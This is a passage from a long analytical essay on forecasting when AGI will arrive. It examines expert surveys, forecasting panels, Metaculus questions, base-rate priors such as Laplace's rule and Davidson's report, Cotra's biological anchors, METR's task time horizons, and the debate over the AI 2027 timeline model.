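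The averaging then exaggerates the difference. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave FAOL a probability near zero and many others gave it a probability near 100%. The combined median is the year in which these two groups average out to 50%, though a typical respondent would not give that year a probability of 50%. His recalculated FAOL curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The HLMI curve rises from 20% to 50% in 16 years. A small change in average opinion can therefore move the FAOL date by a decade or more, so the date's 48-year drop between 2022 and 2023 reflects a smaller change in opinion than it seems to.

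Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One of his reasons is that readers tend to pick whichever date suits them. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. Pooling makes such selection harder, but 2073 could still be wrong. For example, if respondents misread the FAOL question, the pooled date would include half of their error.

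The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and based their answer on whatever the question made them think of. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the combined median by 69 years, whereas all the developments in AI between 2016 and the end of 2024 moved the HLMI date by 19 years. Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date, because a bias that stays constant across surveys doesn't hide a change in the answers. However, between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later, although the FAOL samples in those years were small.

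### A panel that forecasts its own agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the April and May 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

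The year 2050 is conditional, so the panel's overall probability of AGI by then is below 50%. In the earlier notation, p is 80% and G(2050) is 50%, so F(2050) is 40%. F reaches 50% later, when G reaches 62.5%. Both results are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the individual products. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would overstate their view.

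Asking whether panellists will agree that AGI has arrived avoids the problem of writing resolution criteria, but it produces a forecast of when AGI will be recognised, which could be later than when it is achieved. In early 2026, some scholars said that AGI had arrived and others denied it, so most of a panel might accept AGI only years after it first met the definition.

Questions of this kind are also easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first presented this as a plain probability, then corrected its report. The two are different because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of the panel won't.

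The panel gives late dates for AGI even though it expects progress to continue in the near term. The median superforecaster gave an even chance that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030. The panel's dates for AGI are about 20 years later, apparently because panellists think success in software will be slow to spread to every other non-physical profession.

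The panel's conditional date of 2050 is eight years later than the HLMI date in the latest AI Impacts survey, even though HLMI includes physical work and the panel answered 16 months later, after further progress. The panel's requirement for agreement may explain some of the difference. The experts the institute recruited may also hold different views from researchers who publish conference papers.

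### The Metaculus questions

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it at any time, so its dates are much more current than a survey's. On 26 July 2026, the site listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

The weaker question requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, resolve Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The stronger one requires a longer Turing test, broad knowledge, programming ability and the robotic skill to assemble a model car. Neither requires AI to outperform people in every profession, so a forecaster could accept 2032 for the Metaculus question and 2050 for the panel's without contradiction.

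Since one system has to meet every condition, the date depends on whichever condition is met last and on somebody running the tests. A company with a model that can do most paid work has little commercial reason to test how quickly it learns a 1980s video game, so the question could remain open after a capable enough system exists.

Ord notes in a Forethought essay that the average predicted wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Between August 2025 and July 2026, however, the predicted date for weakly general AI moved later.

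The date on the website can move later even if forecasters haven't become more pessimistic. As with the 20-sided die, the expected wait can stay the same as time passes. The passage of time alone could therefore explain a slip of up to 11 months over those 11 months. A longer slip would suggest that forecasters had seen slower progress than they expected on the tests in the question, or that a different group of people was now forecasting.

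### When forecasters read the same news

Sarma and colleagues argue that the general move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it independently. But these methods are only partly independent, because everyone involved saw ChatGPT, and a Metaculus forecaster can look up the latest survey and the best-known models before entering a number.

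The same problem arises within a survey. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is about as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,714 answers to the HLMI question in 2023 would be worth about ten independent answers, and surveying a million more people would not raise that above ten. Nobody can measure the correlation before AGI arrives, but it is unlikely to be close to zero among people who attend the same conferences and follow the same news.

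If ChatGPT was a sound reason to expect AGI sooner, thousands of researchers were right to change their dates, even though they were reacting to the same news. But a reader whose own forecast already accounts for ChatGPT should not move it by the full 13 years because the researchers moved theirs. She learns something new from their reaction only to the extent that they understood the technology better than she did, and it is unclear how much better they understood it. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor citations had a significant effect on respondents' dates for HLMI.

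The shift in the HLMI date from 2060 to 2047 to 2042 is weak evidence that the next survey will give a date in the 2030s. If researchers could foresee that new evidence would make them choose an earlier date next year, they should choose it now. The date did move earlier in all three gaps between surveys, which might mean that researchers keep reacting too little to new evidence. But if each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all three being earlier would still have been one in eight, and the first move was only one year.

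Persistent disagreement among people who share so much information may be more revealing than their average forecast. Ord concludes from it that everyone should have a broad distribution, because having a narrow one means assuming that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to have the more accurate view. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He also notes that Kokotajlo's dates have moved later since 2023 and Erdil's earlier, bringing the two closer together. Both may have learned from the same evidence, or each may have been influenced by the other's side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with short and long timelines did about equally well on questions about 2025, so results so far give little reason to dismiss either group.

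## Base rates from the history of research

A forecaster can ignore recent AI systems and start from a base rate, which avoids the errors that survey respondents may share. Nobody has built AGI, so the base rate has to come from a formula that works without past successes or from other kinds of research.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of N days. He put the chance that it will rise tomorrow at (N + 1) / (N + 2), which is 80% after three sunrises. Simple counting would give 100%, which is far too confident after only three days.

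The same reasoning works for a run of failures. Let x be the chance that researchers build AGI in any given year, and suppose it is the same every year but unknown. Laplace's rule assumes that, before anyone has tried, every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given x, the chance of n years without success is (1 − x)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of x gives

∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1 / (n + 1).

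The chance of n + m years without success is likewise 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1 / (n + 1) gives the chance that m more years will pass without AGI after n years already have:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, AI research had gone 70 years without producing AGI by 2026, at least on demanding definitions. With n = 70 and m = 10, the formula gives a 71/81 chance of no AGI in the next ten years, and so a 12.3% chance of AGI. The median wait is 71 years, and the 80% interval is about 8 to 640 years.

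Under this rule, the median wait grows by a year with every year that passes without AGI. With the 20-sided die, the expected wait stayed at 20 rolls because the player knew how many sides the die had. The forecaster doesn't know the yearly chance of AGI, and each year without it suggests that the chance is lower than she thought.

The rule gives absurd answers for the early years. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Even Herbert Simon's optimistic forecast allowed twenty years. Treating each month, rather than each year, as a separate attempt raises the first-decade figure from 91% to 99%. After 70 years of research, the unit of time hardly affects the ten-year estimate (months give 12.5% instead of 12.3%). The rule's optimistic starting assumption still matters, because only the record of failure keeps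 the estimate down.

### A lower starting chance

Davidson (2021) tried to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy that Karnofsky compared with his own forecast. The report defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson pointed out that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so he replaced the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, q.

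Let b = 1/q − 1. Instead of treating all values of x as equally likely, Davidson gives x the probability density b(1 − x)^(b − 1). Its average is q, and when b is large it puts most of the probability on small values of x. The chance of n years without success is then b / (b + n), and the chance of m more is

(b + n) / (b + n + m).

If q is 1/2, b is 1 and the formula reduces to Laplace's rule. A larger b has the same effect as adding years of failure from before research began. For q = 1/100, the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 is 10/179, or 5.6%. For q = 1/300, it is 10/379, or 2.6%, and the median wait is 369 years.

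Past failures matter much less when the starting chance of success is low. Under Laplace's rule, 70 years of failure cut the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/72. If the starting chance is 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370, because someone who expected a very hard problem has little reason to be surprised that it is still unsolved. This weakens Schank's argument that decades of disappointment show AGI to be far off. Davidson concluded that the failures could justify a probability slightly below 5% for AGI by 2036, but not a very low one. A much lower estimate would require other evidence, or a belief from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

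Davidson's full model also has a setting for how quickly failures reduce the estimate. If the annual chance starts at 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/150 on the setting used here. A setting ten times as responsive would reduce it to 1/600, which he thought was too large a change after a fairly unsurprising run of failures.

The higher the starting chance, q, the more a lack of success should strengthen a suspicion that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% probability that AGI was impossible, and set q at 1/10 if it was possible. By 2020, the lack of success should have raised her probability that AGI is impossible to 67%. With q at 1/300, it would have risen only to 23%.

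### The choice of comparison class

The result now depends mainly on q. To choose q, Davidson used four comparison classes, which are groups of events that resemble AGI in some way.

He gave most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so his cautious estimate was q = 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. A more optimistic assumption of a 50% chance within 50 years gave q = 1/50. He thought q should be at least 1/3000 in any case.

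Two other reference classes gave upper limits on q. For the first, Davidson supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that could transform society. He expected fewer than one to succeed every two decades, and inferred that q should be below 1/100. For the second, he assumed that two technological developments in history had transformed work and society. Because the next such development might not be AGI, he put q below 1/130.

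Davidson's last reference class was notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson thought this class had the best data of the four but was the least relevant to AGI.

The last column of this table applies his formula to the ten years after 2026.

| Comparison class | First-year chance, q | Chance of AGI within ten years |
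|---|---|---|
| Goals of a scientific field, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies in development | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Past technologies that transformed society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Goals of a scientific field, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Goals of a scientific field, lower limit | above 1/3000 | above 0.3% |

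Davidson favoured values of q between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

There is no neutral way to choose the reference class. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested others, including hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. AGI resembles all of these to some extent, and Davidson was unsure what values of q they would give. If a forecaster picks the class after deciding which date seems plausible, the base rate will only reflect that opinion.

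One way to check this reasoning is to apply it to other technologies. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that extend life faster than people age. Davidson replied that stranger cases, such as finding the philosopher's stone, differ from AGI because no serious field is working on them, people have been trying for much longer, and there is more reason to think them impossible. This is a good answer for alchemy but a weaker one for longevity, which serious researchers study. Someone who gives AGI a much higher chance than longevity treatments needs to explain what makes AGI easier.

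### Counting effort instead of years

Counting attempts by calendar year gives a year in which a few dozen people work on AI the same weight as a year in which tens of thousands do. Davidson therefore also counted attempts by research effort, defining each attempt, or trial, as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He used percentages because he didn't know the required effort even to within a factor of ten. If he had counted each researcher-year as one attempt, the growth of the field would have put most of the probability into a period of about twenty years.

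The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. Davidson treated this as the normal rate, at which counting research effort should give the same answer as counting years. His preferred estimate for AI was about 11% a year, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases in effort as a normal year. The 70 years since Dartmouth then count as about 174 normal years, and the next ten count as about 25. With q at 1/300, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 2.6% to 5.0%, because the extra attempts in the next decade outweigh the extra past failures.

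The growth rate is uncertain. Davidson found estimates from 3% to 21% a year, and his probability of AGI by 2036 ranged from 3% to 11% depending on which he used.

In a third version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This quantity has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so this version counts many more attempts in the next decade. Looking ahead from the end of 2020, Davidson gave AGI by 2036 a 4% chance when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power. For the 15%, he also gave half the weight to models that start counting attempts much later than 1956. In one approach, he set the starting chance by estimating how many doublings of computing power equal one doubling of research effort. With his lower spending forecast, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 13% if one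 doubling was enough and 4.4% if it took ten.

His headline forecast combines all three versions. He initially gave each a weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, then reduced the weight of models that had given a higher probability to AGI by 2020. This produced the probabilities Karnofsky cited, 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His ranges of 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100 come from using inputs less and more favourable to AGI.

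Davidson also calculated that the 8% should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and 4.6% is the better figure to use now. Much of the drop is due to time passing, since an 8% chance spread evenly over 16 years would leave about 5.5% after five years.

### When to start counting

Someone could argue that serious attempts at AGI were impossible until about 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Under Laplace's rule, counting failures only from then raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 12.3% to 27%. If q is 1/300, the chance rises only from 2.6% to 3.0%, because the earlier failures had barely lowered it.

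The count could also start in 5000 BC, since people have arguably been trying to automate their work since society began. That cuts the 2.6% to 0.1%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the age of computers. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 was worth only 139 to 220 modern years. Including those years lowers the chance to between 1.7% and 1.9%.

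Another comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* uses the forecaster's own place in history as evidence. If the number of people interested in AGI's arrival grows exponentially until it arrives, about half of them will live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen one probably lives close to AGI's arrival. The argument assumes that the growth continues until AGI, which is part of what the forecaster is trying to find out. Someone could have used the same argument during the expert-systems boom of 1984 to conclude that AGI was probably near.

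### Missing steps and visible progress

The model treats AI research as a series of attempts, any of which might succeed, although research builds on earlier work. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the report, doubted that it makes sense to define a "first trial" with a sensible probability of success, and called the resulting prior "useless".

Davidson accepted that the assumption is unrealistic, since AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. He therefore built models in which AGI needs several independent achievements. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the new models changed the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. For example, the chance was 5.4% with two achievements and 4.2% with one.

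This reply works only if nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. As of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. Hanson's old-timers claimed to know roughly how much was missing. If they were right, that knowledge would matter far more than whether the start date is 1956 or 2000.

The method also ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has learned only how much effort and computing power went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. This person would give the same forecast in 2026 whether the best AI system was a simple chess program or GPT-6 Astra. In 2021, Davidson thought that accounting for AI's abilities should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were still far from AGI. After five more years of rapid progress, ignoring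 those abilities probably makes the estimate too low.

The method also does not distinguish well between definitions of AGI. Davidson acknowledged that his judgements about q might not change if the definition were slightly easier or harder to meet.

Because so many of the inputs are debatable, a single figure such as 4.6% looks more precise than it is. *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* holds that the less precedent an event has, the wider its range of probabilities should be. That seems right here, so the range of 1% to 18% summarizes Davidson's original results better than the central figure of 8%.

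### A starting point for other evidence

Even a rough base rate shows how strong the other evidence for a date must be. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 76% chance of expert-level AI by January 2037. To reach that from a base rate of 4.6%, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 66. Three independent pieces of evidence with ratios of about four each would be almost enough. Someone who is 99% sure that AGI won't arrive by then also needs evidence, but a ratio of about five in the other direction is enough.

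Forecasters who expect AGI within ten years therefore need stronger evidence than those who don't, and how much stronger depends on the base rate. Moving from Laplace's 12.3% to Kokotajlo's figure requires a likelihood ratio of about 23, while starting from the 0.3% at the bottom of the table requires almost 1,000.

Davidson thought a base rate is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is progressing. His example was the number of transistors on a chip, which rose steadily enough for forecasters to extrapolate it directly.

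## Dates drawn from computing power and task length

The computing power developers use to train their largest AI systems and the length of the tasks those systems can complete have both grown steadily for years. Forecasters extrapolate these trends to get dates for AGI, but they have no data on how much computing power, or what task length, would be enough.

### Biological anchors

Kurzweil based his target on the brain's processing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed this idea in far more detail in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

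Her model starts with several estimates of the computation required, which she called anchors. Suppose a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Someone who has lived for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, has used about 10²⁴ operations to learn everything they know. Another anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates between these two. For most of those, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and used the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how much training it would need.

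The model then projects how much computation a developer could afford in year t:

C(t) = S(t) × P(t) × E(t).

S is the most anyone will spend on one training run, P is the number of operations a dollar buys, and E measures how much more each operation achieves as algorithms improve. Their product in year t is C(t), the largest amount of effective computation a training run can use. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by year t is the total probability assigned to computing requirements no larger than C(t).

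Suppose S, P and E each double every two and a half years. Affordable computation then grows eightfold every two and a half years, or tenfold about every 2.8 years. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, so their dates are 47 years apart. Knowing all three trends exactly would therefore still leave a very wide range of dates.

Cotra's median was about 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analyses that use newer trend data in such models give central dates around 2030, because computing power and algorithms have improved faster than the original report assumed.

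### What the brain comparison can support

The trends in price, spending and efficiency are based on measurements, but the step from brain-sized computation to AGI is an assumption, as Sarma and colleagues point out. They add that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to these estimates can move the predicted date by decades.

Developers have already passed the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times the lifetime figure, and GPT-4 was not AGI, so matching a brain's lifetime computation isn't sufficient. This doesn't refute the model, because Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight and had allowed for machines learning less efficiently than people.

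Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The amount a machine needs depends on its algorithm, which nobody knew. He also pointed out that people had tried this before. In 1988 Hans Moravec used a comparison with the brain to project that computers would match human capacity by about 2010. Computers became much more powerful, but AGI did not arrive.

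Karnofsky defended the model in *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines* (2021) as useful for setting rough limits on the date, even if it couldn't identify a year. If developers will be able to afford most of the anchors within this century, for example, it is hard to be confident that AGI won't arrive by 2100.

This is a better use of the model, but AGI could still arrive outside the model's limits. It could come earlier if a better algorithm than any in use needs less computation than the lifetime anchor, or later if researchers have enough computation to repeat evolution but don't know how to set up the process. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against a median of 2050 and weaker against the claim that AGI this century deserves serious probability. The model supports that claim as long as there is some chance that one of its anchors is roughly right.

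Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by adding a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. His model also requires an estimate of how readily AI can replace human researchers. Sarma and colleagues say this estimate dominates the result and is as uncertain as the others. They also say that nobody has systematically replicated either model.

### How METR measures task length

Forecasters can avoid comparisons with the brain by measuring what AI systems do. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined an AI system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. They measured task length by how long a skilled person takes, which is usually much longer than the AI takes.

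METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times.

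For each system, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β].

The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons lay close to a straight line, which implied a doubling every 207 days.

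Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single horizon. If their tasks had been unusually easy for AI, every system's measured horizon would have been too long, but the growth rate would have changed little.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, and the doubling time depended heavily on the years counted. It was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also mattered, as the old set had given 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set contained 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

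To find a system's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

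METR published results from a newer task set on 20 November in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set has much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that systems such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Those two figures are third-hand, so they are best used as a check on METR's earlier results.

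### From sixteen hours to a work-year

If horizons double every D days, the time they take to grow from h to a target H is

D × log₂(H / h).

If the starting point is 16 hours and the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours, task length has to grow 125-fold, which is almost exactly seven doublings.

| Years used to measure growth | Doubling time | From 16 to 2,000 hours | Extra time to reach 20,000 hours |
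|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

Counting from May 2026, AI would reach tasks a work-year long in early 2030, late 2028 or early 2028. The figures in Faisal's article give a similar answer of mid-2028, counting from Astra's release. Growth from a 40-hour week to a work-year takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months each.

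Because growth is exponential, errors in the starting point change the forecast dates relatively little. The 20% correction in March moved them by only one or two months. Going from one end of the interval for Opus 4.6 to the other, from 5 to 66 hours, moves them by one to two years. Raising the target task length tenfold adds 0.8 to 1.8 years, so two forecasters who disagree greatly about how long a task AGI must manage may still give similar dates.

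Kwa and colleagues did a similar calculation in 2025 for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The long-run trend gave a central date of mid-2029, while the faster trend since 2024 gave at least an even chance of reaching that horizon by the end of 2027. If AI really could complete week-long tasks by September 2026, it would reach month-long tasks by spring 2027 at the recent pace. So far, the faster trend has matched progress more closely.

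A confidence interval around such a date can leave out major sources of uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also extends METR's trend to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year, and calculates a range by repeating the fit 10,000 times with different selections of AI systems. It states that the range leaves out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, and that the dates apply only if the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real ones, neither of which their calculated range includes.

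### Whether a long horizon would amount to AGI

No experiment has shown that AI with a work-year horizon would be AGI. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees often begin to be useful after about a month. This argument is plausible for people, but an AI system may be far better at software than at anything else, so Marcus's objection to benchmarks applies here too.

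METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some necessary kind of work is a thousand times shorter than in software, it is ten doublings behind, so AI would reach any given horizon there 2.4 to 5.4 years later at the same growth rate. If growth is slower, the delay could be much longer.

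The 50% success rate is also a choice, and most jobs require a higher one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so using them would delay each date in the table by roughly six to seventeen months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an AI has a constant chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under that model, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the measured gap is somewhat larger than the model predicts.

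Requiring higher reliability makes a much bigger difference. If the failure rate is constant, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR's curve gives about five minutes if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Both numbers are estimates, since METR says it would need many more very short tasks to test 99% reliability. But they suggest that requiring 99% reliability would add 1.5 to 4 years, more than a tenfold increase in task length would.

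METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because a computer can score them and the instructions contain everything a newcomer needs. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours may therefore take someone who knows the code only one to three.

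Witkin goes too far in *Against the METR graph* by concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin bases this on the unrealistic tasks and the small, unrepresentative sample of people. Kwa and colleagues divided their longer tasks by how messy they were, counting features such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. If that also holds for real work, messiness delays the date but doesn't stop the trend.

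However, even the messier tasks in that comparison had automatic scoring. Some of the November tests did not, and AI did badly on them. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results matter for predicting dates because developers train AI most easily where a computer can check the answer, so progress in coding may not carry over to choosing a research question.

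The problem gets worse as the tasks get longer. A participant in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained. A year-long project usually involves colleagues, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is good. It is unclear what a self-contained 2,000-hour task would look like, or whether anyone would spend a year being timed on one.

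### Whether the trend will last

The table assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using METR's data on 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time people need, instead of assuming a fixed relationship. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

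Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but their result is a reason to be careful with the 89-day doubling time. METR put the horizon of GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, at about five minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 took place in the range where longer tasks were hardly harder. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to the one METR assumes. That is reassuring for an extrapolation that begins at 16 hours, although few of the tasks are long enough to show whether the relationship continues to hold.

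The causes of the growth may change too. Developers have recently put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that this sped up the trend to about a tenfold increase a year. It also argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending and can no longer grow as fast. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also a tenfold increase a year, so there was no sign of this slowdown by November 2026.

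Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow the trend and the automation of AI research to accelerate it. If AI begins to do much of the work of improving AI, progress could be faster than even the fastest row of the table. AI 2027 builds its forecasts around this possibility.

### The AI 2027 model and its critics

In the *AI 2027* scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI systems become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. To support the scenario's dates, Eli Lifland and others wrote a separate timeline model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply.

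One version of the model extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The authors had to judge for themselves how long that horizon would be. They also gave substantial probability to growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

That assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes D months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

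D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months, instead of the 28 they would take at four months each. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a forecaster would get the same 40 months for an AI that could manage one-second tasks as for one that could manage hour-long tasks.

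In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal made this a main point of a long critique, arguing that the authors had given little justification for the faster curve, that it fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and that it largely determined the result regardless of the horizon AI had reached. The blogger also questioned several of the model's parameters, including how much AI was already speeding up research.

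Lifland and his co-authors acknowledged some of the errors and revised the model, but they defended the shape of the curve. They argued that someone who can complete a one-year project may need few new skills to complete a two-year project. They also argued that an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

The second argument shows that growth must at some point become faster than exponential if AI is ever to surpass people at tasks of every length. It doesn't show that this had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right number. METR's data at the time supported titotal. According to METR, an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which also reaches infinity on a fixed date. The shorter doubling times since then are some evidence for faster-than-exponential growth,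 but a single step up in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length, would also explain them.

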